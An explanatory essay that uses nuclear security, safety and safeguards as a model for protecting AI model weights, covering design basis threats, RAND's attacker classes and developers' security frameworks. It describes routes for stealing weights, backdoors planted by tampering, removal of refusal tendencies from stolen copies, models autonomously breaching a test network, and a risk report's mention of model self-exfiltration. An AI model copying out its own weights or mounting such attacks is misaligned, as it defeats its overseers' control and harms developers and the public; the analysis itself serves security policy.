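# Nuclear security against theft and sabotage as a model for AI assurance

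## Safety, security and safeguards: three kinds of nuclear assurance

Nuclear security means preventing, detecting and responding to theft, sabotage and other malicious acts against nuclear material and the sites that hold it. It includes guards, fences, sensors, background checks on staff, and laws against smuggling plutonium. Governments and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) distinguish it from nuclear safety, which is about preventing accidents and limiting their harm. They also distinguish it from safeguards, the IAEA's measures to verify that a state does not divert nuclear material to weapons.

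Nuclear safety, security and safeguards all provide assurance, meaning evidence that outsiders can rely on when someone claims to be managing a dangerous activity properly. The outsider might be a country downwind of a reactor, or one on another continent that fears a bomb made from stolen uranium. Artificial intelligence (AI) has begun to raise the same kind of problem. The most capable AI models are computer files. A thief who copies the files can run the model, and the harm could reach beyond the country where the theft took place. Other governments therefore have reason to want evidence of how well the holders protect these files, and nuclear practice offers three different ways to provide it.

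### Three inspectors at one store

A hypothetical plant that makes fuel for research reactors holds 30 kilograms of uranium metal in its strongroom. The metal is 90 per cent uranium-235, so it contains 27 kilograms of that isotope, and it could be used in a weapon. Natural uranium is only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines uranium as highly enriched when the share is 20 per cent or more.

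A safety inspector would want to know whether the store could have an accident. If too much of this metal comes too close together, especially with water around it, a chain reaction can start and give anyone nearby a lethal dose of radiation, even if nobody meant any harm. The precautions are routine and include small containers, fixed gaps between them, a limit on how much metal may be out on a bench at once, an alarm and an evacuation drill. The IAEA's *Nuclear Safety and Security Glossary* (2022) defines safety as proper operating conditions, the prevention of accidents and the mitigation of their consequences, which together protect workers, the public and the environment from "undue radiation risks".

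A security inspector starts from people who might intend harm, such as an armed gang that breaks in and leaves with a container, or a technician who carries out a little material at a time or sets fire to the building. The IAEA's glossary defines nuclear security in terms of "criminal or intentional unauthorized acts", whether the target is nuclear material, other radioactive material or the facility around it. The IAEA acknowledges that there is no exact line between safety and security. Safety covers harmful exposure to radiation whatever the cause, so an arsonist's fire falls under both. Safety and security measures can also conflict. A door that lets staff escape quickly when the radiation alarm sounds will also let a thief out quickly. *Objective and Essential Elements of a State's Nuclear Security Regime* (2013), the top document in the IAEA's series of security guidance, tells states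 to design the two sets of measures together so that neither compromises the other.

A safeguards inspector suspects the owner, and checks whether the government itself has moved uranium out of the strongroom and into a weapons programme. In most countries the IAEA counts any removal of material from peaceful activities to make nuclear explosives "or for purposes unknown" as diversion, so inspectors who find material missing do not also have to show that it went into a weapon. The *Safeguards Glossary* lists ways of hiding a diversion, most of which only the host government could easily use: falsifying the plant's records, replacing missing items with dummies, borrowing uranium from another site for the length of an inspection, or obstructing inspectors' access.

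Safeguards and physical protection also use different quantities. Safeguards inspectors work with a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which the IAEA cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. For highly enriched uranium it is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, so the imagined store holds slightly more than one. The agency estimates that a state with everything else ready would need seven to ten days to turn such metal into bomb components, and it uses such estimates to set how quickly inspectors must be able to detect a loss. In physical protection, meaning the guards, barriers, sensors and procedures around the material, the strictest category begins at 5 kilograms. A theft of 6 kilograms would therefore be a very serious security failure, though it would be less than a quarter of a significant quantity.

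### The state as protector and as suspect

Nuclear security relies on the state to protect its nuclear material, whereas safeguards check whether the state itself is diverting that material to weapons. A government has its own strong reasons to keep terrorists away from its uranium, so outsiders who ask about security mostly doubt its competence, budget or diligence. When they ask about diversion, they doubt its honesty, so its own word cannot settle the question. This difference explains most of the limits on what foreigners may see.

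The IAEA says that responsibility for nuclear security "rests entirely with the State". The state passes the law, sets up a regulator independent of the industry and gives the licence-holder, here the fuel plant, the prime responsibility for protection. The guidance covers civil material, and each state decides whether to apply it to military stocks. But the agency acknowledges in the same document that one state's security may depend on how well other states manage theirs. People in other countries therefore share the risk from a badly guarded store but have no right to inspect it.

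The IAEA's International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) sends experts to review a country's nuclear security at that country's request. It carried out five missions between July 2024 and June 2025, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Report 2025* (2025). The IPPAS guidelines, quoted in the Stanley Center's *Making the IAEA IPPAS General and Sustainable* (2019), describe a mission as "not a regulatory inspection or an audit". The field's main treaty, the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, also lets a state withhold information that would jeopardise the protection of that material, under an article reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). This secrecy has a sound purpose, because a list of a facility's weak points would be very useful to a thief, but it can also hide poor security.

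Safety is more open, partly because an account of how a plant avoids accidents gives less away. The IAEA notes that safety is also a national responsibility, with national regulators overseeing the operators. But the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty about power plants, requires its parties to report every three years and to answer written questions from other parties. Eighty-seven parties attended the April 2026 meeting, according to *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), an account by the French regulator ASNR. The duty to report is weakly enforced, and the Convention's *Summary Report* (2026) names thirteen parties that sent no report.

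States can also request safety reviews by foreign experts. For power plants, the IAEA's *What happens after an OSART mission?* explains that the restriction on a mission's report lifts after 90 days unless the host country requests otherwise. The IAEA reviewed 35 follow-up visits between 2012 and 2018 and found that operators had resolved over 95 per cent of the findings or were making satisfactory progress on them. The imagined fuel plant would fall outside the treaty, but its operator could ask for the separate review that the IAEA's *Guidelines for the Peer Review of Operational Safety of Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2024) describe.

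The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, in an article that the disarmament website Hiroshima for Peace quotes. Inspectors count and measure material, compare the results with the state's records, seal containers and leave cameras running between visits. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states in 2025, along with nearly 1,400 cameras and more than 24,000 seals.

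For a long time, IAEA safeguards focused mainly on material that states had declared. After undeclared material and activities were discovered in some states, the agency set out in the 1990s to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. This led to the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Completeness is still harder to show than correctness. For 2024, the IAEA drew conclusions for 175 of the 190 states under safeguards, but it concluded for only 75 that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities. The agency aims to provide "credible assurances" rather than certainty, and to deter states through the risk of early detection.

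The NPT exempts the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises from mandatory safeguards. They accept safeguards voluntarily, at facilities that the IAEA picks from lists the states provide. The five include the United States and China, where the leading AI developers work.

| | Nuclear safety | Nuclear security | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what is feared | Equipment faults, human error, natural disasters | Thieves, saboteurs and disloyal staff | The government itself |
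| Who is responsible | The operator, under a national regulator | The state, which puts prime responsibility on the operator | The state declares and accounts for its material; the IAEA verifies |
| What outsiders may see | National reports on power plants; sites that the state opens to foreign reviewers | Whatever the state chooses to show invited experts | Records, material and facilities, as the agreement provides |
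| Whether international checks are compulsory | Reports on power plants are, for treaty members; review missions are not | No | Yes for NPT members without nuclear weapons; no for the five nuclear-weapon states |
| What is published | Many review reports, unless the host objects | News that a mission took place, within the limits of confidentiality | Yearly conclusions about states, without the inspection plans |

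### Why weapons-usable material is the bottleneck

Nuclear security can concentrate on guarding material because material is the hardest thing for a terrorist group to get. Case Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, judge that a modern nuclear weapon is probably beyond any non-state group, but think that one might build a crude device from public information. Such a group could hardly make the material itself. Enriching uranium requires an industrial plant that repeatedly separates two almost identical isotopes. Producing plutonium requires a reactor, followed by chemical extraction from intensely radioactive fuel. The IAEA estimates that even a state with tested facilities would need three to twelve months to turn low-enriched uranium into finished bomb components, compared with seven to ten days if it started with highly enriched metal. Theft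 skips the stage that takes a state's resources, so a defender who keeps hold of the material blocks the whole project, however much the group has learned about bomb design. Sabotage is different because an attacker who wants to release radiation from a power station has to reach its safety systems and needs no stolen uranium.

### Model weights

An AI model also has a bottleneck, which is its weights. A language model turns text into lists of numbers, multiplies and adds them through a long fixed sequence of steps, and produces a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out more or less random. In training, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text, measures how wrong its predictions are, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. This process repeats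 for months on very large clusters of chips. Nearly everything the model can do ends up in the weights.

The software that runs a model is much the same from one model to the next, and good versions are free to download. Anyone who has the weights, a description of how they fit together and enough suitable chips can run the model without repeating the training. Running it takes a small fraction of the hardware that training took, though serving millions of customers takes far more. The files are also easy to move. One trillion weights at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, which fits on a single commercial drive and can be sent over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about four and a half hours.

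Stocktaking can reveal that a kilogram of uranium is missing, but it can't reveal the theft of a model's weights, because the thief takes a copy and leaves the original in place. The thief can then make more copies, and nobody could be confident of recovering them. The developer also loses control of how people use the model. Ordinary customers use it through the developer's servers, so the developer can watch for abuse and close accounts. The developer can't monitor someone who has the weights, and that person can also retrain the copy a little to weaken its tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

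Tampering is the counterpart of sabotage. An attacker who can alter the weights, or the data and code that produce them, could make the model worse at its job or plant a behaviour that appears only in response to a certain phrase. Reading through a trillion weights would not reveal such a behaviour. The developer can detect later alterations by recording a cryptographic fingerprint of the finished file, a short code that will almost certainly change if any of the weights does, but this cannot detect tampering that happened during training.

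Nuclear security also has to deal with insiders, whom the IAEA defines as people with authorised access to facilities, activities or sensitive information who could commit a malicious act or help someone else commit one. The definition fits an AI company with little change, and the problem there may well be worse. A strongroom for nuclear material can stay shut for weeks, but model weights in use sit in the memory of many machines at once, and some employees load, test and change them as part of their daily work.

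At an AI company, a safety inspector would examine whether the model could do harm that nobody intended, a security inspector whether a thief or a disloyal employee could reach the weights, and a safeguards inspector whether the company or its government is using the model in ways it has promised not to. Protecting weights seems to be the security inspector's job. Governments would accept the security pattern most easily, since it leaves them in charge and lets them keep their secrets. But foreigners would depend on what the holder chose to show them, and would learn nothing about what the holder did with the model.

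## Deciding which attackers to plan for

The security inspector at the imagined fuel plant can't judge its fence or its guards without some idea of who might attack. A fence that stops a burglar won't stop a dozen trained men with explosives. Nuclear states therefore set a design basis threat in advance, an official description of the attackers a facility's protection must be able to defeat. The operator designs its defences against that description, and the regulator judges them against it. AI developers also publish statements about which thieves they expect to stop, but they write these themselves.

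### How a state writes a design basis threat

Under the IAEA's guidance on design basis threats, revised in 2021, police, intelligence services, the armed forces and the nuclear regulator first pool what they know about people who might want to steal nuclear material or damage a nuclear site. For each group, they record its motives, numbers, weapons, explosives, vehicles, technical and computer skills, money, tactics and possible help from insiders.

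Officials then turn this list into a description that an engineer can use. Suppose the fuel plant's government knows of a smuggling gang of eight with pistols and a contact in the haulage trade, a terrorist cell of five with automatic rifles and explosives, and some hackers who have broken into a factory's control system. It might drop any group that has neither the wish nor the means to attack a nuclear site, and combine the rest into six people with automatic rifles, explosives, a truck and some hacking skill, helped by one employee who can switch off alarms. No real group needs to match this description. The government may add a margin for groups that nobody has discovered, or remove a weapon that no operator could afford to defend against, so the final text is partly a political decision. The responsible authority approves it, shares it confidentially with the operators who need it, and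 reviews it periodically and after any event that changes the threat.

The United States publishes an outline of its version in section 73.1 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian sites, sets out one threat of sabotage and one of theft. The theft threat applies from the same 5 kilograms as the strictest category of physical protection, or from smaller amounts of plutonium, so it would cover the imagined strongroom. Operators must assume well-trained attackers who are "willing to kill or be killed", carry automatic weapons and explosives, and may come in several groups through several entrances. The attackers have help from an employee, who may only pass on information or may join in the violence. The rule separately lists an insider threat, vehicle bombs on land and water, and cyberattack.

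The NRC publishes the kind of attacker an American plant prepares for, but keeps the number of attackers and the size of their bombs secret. A foreign government therefore can't tell whether the plant could hold off five attackers or fifteen.

The NRC has been slow to revise the threat that plants must plan for. In February 1993, terrorists exploded a truck bomb under the World Trade Center in New York, and an intruder drove through a gate at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The NRC added vehicle bombs to the threat in August 1994. It ordered the next major strengthening in April 2003, 19 months after the attacks of September 2001, and put the new threat into the published regulation in 2007.

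### Where the operator's duty stops

In the 1960s a Florida electricity company applied to build reactors at Turkey Point, on the coast south of Miami, and an objector argued that they should be designed to withstand an attack from Cuba. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, responded in 1967 with a rule, still in force, that applicants don't have to design plants to withstand attack by an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person". A federal appeals court upheld the rule the following year. The reasoning was that national defence was the government's responsibility and that a power company couldn't realistically provide it.

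For attackers short of an army, the NRC roughly asks whether a private guard force can reasonably be expected to defeat them. For that reason, it declined in 2007 to add aircraft attacks to the design basis threat and left them to the armed forces and the aviation authorities. The IAEA's guidance divides responsibility the same way, which at least on paper leaves someone responsible for every attacker. The operator must defeat the design basis threat, with help from the state where the plan provides for it, and the state is responsible for anything stronger.

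The weakness of this arrangement is that whoever decides which attackers an operator must plan for may include only those the operator can afford to defend against. In 2006, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the NRC's post-2001 revision. It found that NRC staff had softened some of their proposals after the nuclear industry objected, which made it appear that what was feasible for the industry had influenced how staff described the terrorists.

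### RAND's five classes of attacker

The best-known counterpart for AI comes from the American research organisation RAND (2024). Its researchers interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six government information security specialists. They sorted attacking operations into five classes by their people, time, money and existing access. They also defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which should probably defeat the corresponding class of operation.

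| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Rough upper size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million |
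| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, years, $1 billion |

The researchers also listed 38 routes, in nine groups, by which an attacker could reach the weights. They include guessing passwords, bribing staff, placing a spy among job applicants, armed break-in and military takeover. With the experts' help, the researchers scored each route from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker, according to how likely a single operation using it was to succeed against an ordinary technology company. Eight routes were probably out of reach for the three weaker classes but open to at least one of the two state classes. A developer that planned only for criminals could therefore leave those eight unguarded.

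The experts agreed much less about states than about amateurs and criminals, even though governments most need a reliable estimate at the top of the scale. RAND thinks the scores there may well be too low. Many of the national security experts told the researchers that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a list of public cases will miss most of them.

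Because the classes are public, a foreign government can look up what a developer's claim to meet SL3 means, which it can't do with the NRC's secret numbers. But RAND offers its levels as information for security teams, not as a complete standard. The levels also cover only theft of the weights, not tampering, whereas a nuclear design basis threat includes sabotage.

### The attackers that developers leave out

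The main set of protections at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) and is meant to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026), the appendix on weight security in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) excludes sophisticated insiders and states that combine previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic also acknowledges in the appendix that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently withstand such attackers.

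Anthropic settled the wording on insiders in May 2025, eight days before it released its first model under the standard. Its policy then counted anyone who had standing access to the systems that process the weights, or who could request temporary access, as a sophisticated insider. State hackers stayed in scope as long as they used broad, untargeted methods. This looks odd from the nuclear side, because the American nuclear rule requires operators to assume that an employee is helping the attackers, whereas Anthropic promised the least protection against the employees who could most easily take the weights. It also promised less than SL3, which includes insiders.

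The definition may also exclude people outside the company. Anthropic runs its models on other companies' machines, and a critic complained that executives at those companies might be able to reach the weights. The critic received a brief reply pointing to the May change. In *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, the critic concluded that Anthropic now treated such executives as sophisticated insiders and had therefore stopped promising protection against them. This is the critic's interpretation, which Anthropic did not state explicitly.

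Other developers set out their security requirements differently. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's levels directly. It recommended SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. RAND's definition of SL2 does not cover attacks by insiders or states. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 listed types of control, such as layered defences and restricted access, but did not grade the attackers they had to stop. An outsider comparing the three documents would find a list of excluded attackers in one, a set of target levels in another and a list of measures in the third.

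Anthropic's candour has some value, since a foreign government learns more from a stated gap than from a general promise of strong security. But the company writes the threat statement it has to meet, and it could change the wording just before the standard first applied. A nuclear operator can't issue its own design basis threat, though it can lobby for a weaker one, as the American industry did.

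Anthropic also considers the model it is protecting as a possible attacker, which has no equivalent in nuclear security. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) lists "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of the company and runs elsewhere, among the ways its models could cause a catastrophe. The report rates the overall risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models as "very low but not negligible".

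### How quickly the threat changes

On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published a result that bears directly on RAND's classes. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, a simulated company network built by the institute, without human help in every run that finished. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

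Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the network took five months to design, build and secure, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The network followed many recommended defensive practices, and its builders had left no deliberate way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. Twelve runs are a small sample, but if GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network were below about 78 per cent, the chance of it succeeding in all 12 would be less than 5 per cent.

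Several conditions favoured the models. The institute switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The lack of a security team may matter most. The security company Irregular also tested the earlier of the two models. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a score of 52 per cent on evading detection, compared with 51 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two sets of results are reasonably consistent if the new models have become much better at getting through barriers but hardly any better at staying unnoticed.

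Even so, $168 is well under the $1,000 budget of RAND's weakest class of attacker. RAND defined the classes by labour and money because these used to be a fair guide to skill. An amateur still can't buy GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards, and Zero Energy is not the network of a frontier developer. But if a similar model became freely available, someone with an amateur's budget could attempt things that used to take a professional team, and RAND would need to rescore its table of what each class can do.

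Attackers can also try more often when an attack needs few resources. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 5 per cent, 20 attempts give about a 64 per cent chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, because a defender who notices the first may block the rest, which is another reason detection matters.

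Some evidence suggests that the change has reached real attackers. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), which covers misuse of its models from December 2025 to August 2026, concludes that AI has removed much of the advantage in labour and tools that state-backed groups had over individuals. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a low-skilled attacker who used several commercial AI services in February to launch a widespread attack. But the compromised devices had weak passwords and no second login check. Even SL1 requires better protection than that, so the case provides little evidence about who could steal from an AI developer.

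This speed causes trouble for a fixed threat statement. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, became the first to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra on the hardened network about seven months later, from 10 to 13 November. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that it had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer". The NRC took more than twice those seven months to respond to the 1993 truck bomb, and did so again after the attacks of September 2001.

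Safeguards on commercial models don't hold the threat back for long either, because users can remove them from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. On the institute's earlier and easier network, open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by about seven months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. If the same gap held for Zero Energy, then by the middle of 2027 anyone could download a model able to break into it. A yearly review of the threat statement would be too slow. A developer or government could instead review it whenever a new model clearly beats the last one on a test like this, before the new model's release.

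### When the thief is a state

The nuclear division of labour works partly because foreign states rarely steal nuclear material. A government rich enough to raid a fuel plant in another country can usually get uranium more safely, and an armed raid would be an act of war, which the victim's army exists to deter. Stealing model weights is much more attractive. A rival state could do it from its own territory, deny it afterwards, and avoid paying for a very expensive training run. According to the blog post on Anthropic's August report, the incentive to steal weights grows as developers close off the other ways of getting unrestricted use of a model.

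State attackers also have far more people than any company's security team. RAND cites a 2023 statement by the FBI director implying that China had more than 175,000 hackers. Nuclear sites have had trouble with such opponents too. RAND's list of severe breaches at organisations that had invested heavily in security includes the Iranian nuclear programme and American nuclear power plants.

If AI followed the nuclear rule, the developer would be responsible for defending against criminals and ordinary insiders, and its government against foreign intelligence services. Anthropic excludes roughly the attackers that this rule would leave to the government. The rule is harder to apply to AI because an army can intercept invaders before they reach a reactor, but no government force stands between a foreign hacker and a company's servers. The hacker's traffic arrives mixed with that of millions of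 customers, so whatever finally stops it has to be inside the systems the developer builds and runs.

A developer can't do the whole job either. The first step in writing a design basis threat is an intelligence assessment, and a private company sees little beyond its own network. Only a government can search intelligence files on a job applicant, arrest a foreign agent or threaten another state with retaliation. So for AI, it probably makes more sense to divide the duty by task than by the strength of the attacker. The government would describe the threat, warn of particular operations and pursue spies. The developer would build defences meant to withstand states, and the government would test them.

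Funding is harder to settle. Isolating weights well enough for SL4 or SL5 slows down research and customer service, and a company that did it alone would fall behind competitors. A government could impose the same requirement on every developer under its jurisdiction, or pay for part of the work as national defence, but neither step would bind developers abroad. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is a modest start. Developers who sign its security chapter must say which attackers their measures are meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. They decide which other attackers to expect, including whether to plan for foreign states.

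A government that took on more of the duty would also learn how the developer stores the weights, who can reach them and where the defences are weak. A foreign government worried about criminals would probably welcome that involvement, but one that feared what the host government might do with the model would have a new reason to worry. No design basis threat would help, because the state that writes it doesn't list itself among the attackers.

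## Deciding what to protect and how strongly

The imagined fuel plant doesn't need to protect all its uranium equally. Most nuclear material can't be used in a bomb without a lot more work, and guarding all of it like weapons material would cost far more than the risk justifies. Nuclear states therefore use a graded approach, giving stronger protection to whatever would be more useful or harmful in the wrong hands. AI developers have adopted this idea and promise stronger security for models with more dangerous abilities. But they have no agreed way to measure those abilities, and a rival can copy much of what makes a model valuable without access to its weights.

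### Three categories of nuclear material

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material sorts material into three categories, with the most dangerous in Category I. The IAEA's 2011 recommendations use the same scheme, and the NRC's *Appendix M to Part 110* reprints the IAEA's table. The table covers plutonium, enriched uranium and uranium-233, a bomb-usable isotope that reactors make from thorium.

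| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 2 kg or more | Over 500 g, under 2 kg | Over 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium-233 | 2 kg or more | Over 500 g, under 2 kg | Over 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium with 20% or more uranium-235 | 5 kg or more | Over 1 kg, under 5 kg | Over 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| Uranium with 10% to under 20% | None | 10 kg or more | Over 1 kg, under 10 kg |
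| Uranium above the natural level but under 10% | None | None | 10 kg or more |

The Convention sets a level of protection for each category of material during international shipment and storage along the way. According to the annex, as reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, Category III material need only be stored in an area with controlled access. Category II material needs constant surveillance, by guards or electronic devices, and a barrier with few entrances. For Category I, the state must also admit only people it has found trustworthy, and the guards must be in close contact with forces that could respond to an attack. For material below Category III, the IAEA recommends only "prudent management practice".

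Suppose the plant also has 100 kilograms of uranium enriched to 15 per cent and a tonne of power-station fuel enriched to 4 per cent, besides the 30 kilograms of 90 per cent metal in its strongroom. The metal is well above the threshold for Category I. The 15 per cent uranium is in Category II, and no amount of it would reach Category I. The power-station fuel is in Category III, even though it contains 40 kilograms of uranium-235, compared with 27 in the metal.

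The ranking makes sense because the categories reflect how hard it would be to make a nuclear explosive from the material, as the IAEA explains in its guidance on applying the recommendations. A thief would need a lorry to carry away the power-station fuel and an enrichment plant to make an explosive from it, while six kilograms of the strongroom's metal would take up about a third of a litre.

An owner can also lower a stock's category by diluting it. Mixing the strongroom's metal with about 780 kilograms of natural uranium would produce roughly 810 kilograms enriched to 4 per cent, which belongs in Category III. *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026), a paper from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit group, reports that more than 20 countries have pledged not to use highly enriched uranium in new civilian facilities. Two of them, Nigeria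 and Poland, have since got rid of their stocks. The IAEA's 2011 recommendations contain no explicit guidance on doing this, but the agency is now updating them for the first time in more than a decade.

One concession in the table looks doubtful. Used reactor fuel that would otherwise be in Category I or II may drop one category while its radiation exceeds 1 gray per hour at one metre. At that rate, a thief standing one metre away would need several hours to absorb about 4 grays, a dose that kills roughly half of the people who receive it without treatment. This might deter a smuggler who wants to survive, but it would do less to deter the attackers in the American design basis threat, who are willing to die.

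### Grading a site by the harm sabotage could do

The material categories alone would badly understate the protection a nuclear power station needs. Its fresh fuel is usually in Category III, but an attack on the reactor's cooling could spread radioactive material over a wide area. The IAEA therefore tells states to grade sites separately by the radiological harm that sabotage could cause.

Each state sets one threshold for "unacceptable" consequences and another for "high" ones. If the worst attack would stay below the "unacceptable" threshold, the operator only has to secure safety equipment and control access to it. Above that threshold, the required protection increases with the potential consequences. If the consequences could reach the "high" threshold, the state should base its requirements on a design basis threat, as it should for Category I material.

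Grading relies on consequences partly because planners can't estimate the other parts of the risk well. In its simplest form, the risk from an attack is the probability that someone attempts it, multiplied by the probability that the attempt succeeds and by the resulting harm. The IAEA acknowledges that both probabilities are very difficult to quantify. It allows planners to assume that an attempt is certain, so they can compare defences using only the probability of success and the harm.

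Within a site, the operator gives the strongest protection to its vital areas, where sabotage could lead to high radiological consequences. In a simplified reactor, the core stays cool as long as either of two pumps is running, and both pumps draw on one water tank. An attacker could cause a meltdown by destroying the tank or both pumps. An operator who secures the tank and one pump room blocks both routes and doesn't need to fortify the second pump room. A real reactor has many more combinations, and engineers analyze them with the same kind of diagrams they use to study accidents.

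### Thresholds for AI models

AI developers set their thresholds by what a model can do. Under Anthropic's policy in 2025, ASL-3 protections applied to a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate the measures it would take on its own from those it recommends to the whole industry.

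OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack and AI self-improvement. In biology, a model reaches High if it could give novices meaningful help creating a known threat. It reaches Critical if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. A model at High needs stronger security controls, and one at Critical needs safeguards even during development.

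Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommends SL3, between its SL2 and SL4 thresholds, for a model that substantially speeds up AI progress. It recommends only SL2 for a model that helps with biological weapons. Ranking research ability higher is defensible, since a thief could use a stolen research model to build more capable models, but it is a judgement about two very different harms. The nuclear table doesn't require that kind of judgement because it ranks everything by a single use, making a bomb.

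Applying these thresholds is harder than writing them, because people argue about whether an AI model is over the line as well as about where the line should be. By contrast, the fuel plant's operator can weigh a container and measure its enrichment, and a foreign inspector who repeats the measurements will get almost the same answer. People can argue about whether 5 kilograms is the right threshold, but they can't argue for long about whether a particular store is over it.

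A capability test gives only a lower limit on what a model can do, since better prompts, more computing time or better tools might bring out an ability the testers missed. High scores are also hard to interpret. A model that answers virology questions well may be of little help to a novice trying to grow a virus in a laboratory. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025 because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it hadn't established that it had. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) calls controlled tests "ambiguous evidence" of dangerous biological uses and says the company introduced strong safeguards anyway.

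Watching real use doesn't settle how dangerous an ability is either. Anthropic describes a researcher who used Claude to compile an atlas of venom toxins and then design new ones. The stated aim was to find painkillers and other medicines, but the same work could have produced paralysing agents. The danger of this ability depended on the researcher's intent, whereas a uranium stock has the same enrichment level whoever owns it.

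When it is unclear how much protection a model needs, choosing the stronger level is a sensible rule for one cautious company. The rule would be harder to enforce under an international regime, because a government that had to pay for the stronger protection would have a reason to run weak tests and report finding nothing.

The closest AI equivalent to a kilogram is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into a model. A developer can count these, and an outsider could check the count against records of chips and electricity. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), cites an estimate that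 the compute needed for a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer could match a 10²⁵-operation model two years later with an eighth of the compute, about 1.25 × 10²⁴ operations, which is well below the Act's threshold.

Plutonium doesn't become easier to use in this way, so the nuclear thresholds can stay in place for decades. For AI, a regime might use a compute threshold to decide which models need testing, lower that threshold regularly, and keep a model in the stricter category until test results justify moving it down.

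### What else is worth stealing

A developer has to protect more than model weights. The RAND report deals with algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems cheaper or more capable. A developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but insights are spread across code, documents, messages and employees' memories, and many are short enough to explain in conversation.

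Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways an attacker could obtain insights and define five insight security levels, matched to RAND's five classes of attacker. The experts they consulted considered spying through human contacts highly feasible for every class, including amateurs. An employee can also accidentally reveal an idea in a conference talk. The main defence is to divide up information, staff and computer systems so that few people know the whole method.

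The first two levels are largely good practice that many developers may already follow, and the third adds formal classification of data and separate networks. The top two would probably change how a company works, since they include isolated and shielded buildings, government-style vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel. The researchers expect these measures to slow work down more than equally strong protection of weights would, because the measures affect daily conversations. The researchers suggest a developer might reasonably protect its weights to the fourth level and its insights only to the second.

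Whether that is a good choice depends on the attacker. A terrorist group couldn't do much with a stolen training method because it doesn't have the thousands of chips needed to use it, just as a bomb design is of little use without uranium. A rival state or company may have the chips, and could gain more from a stolen method than from a stolen model because it could use the method to improve every model it trained afterwards. Training code is similarly valuable because it contains many of the insights in working form.

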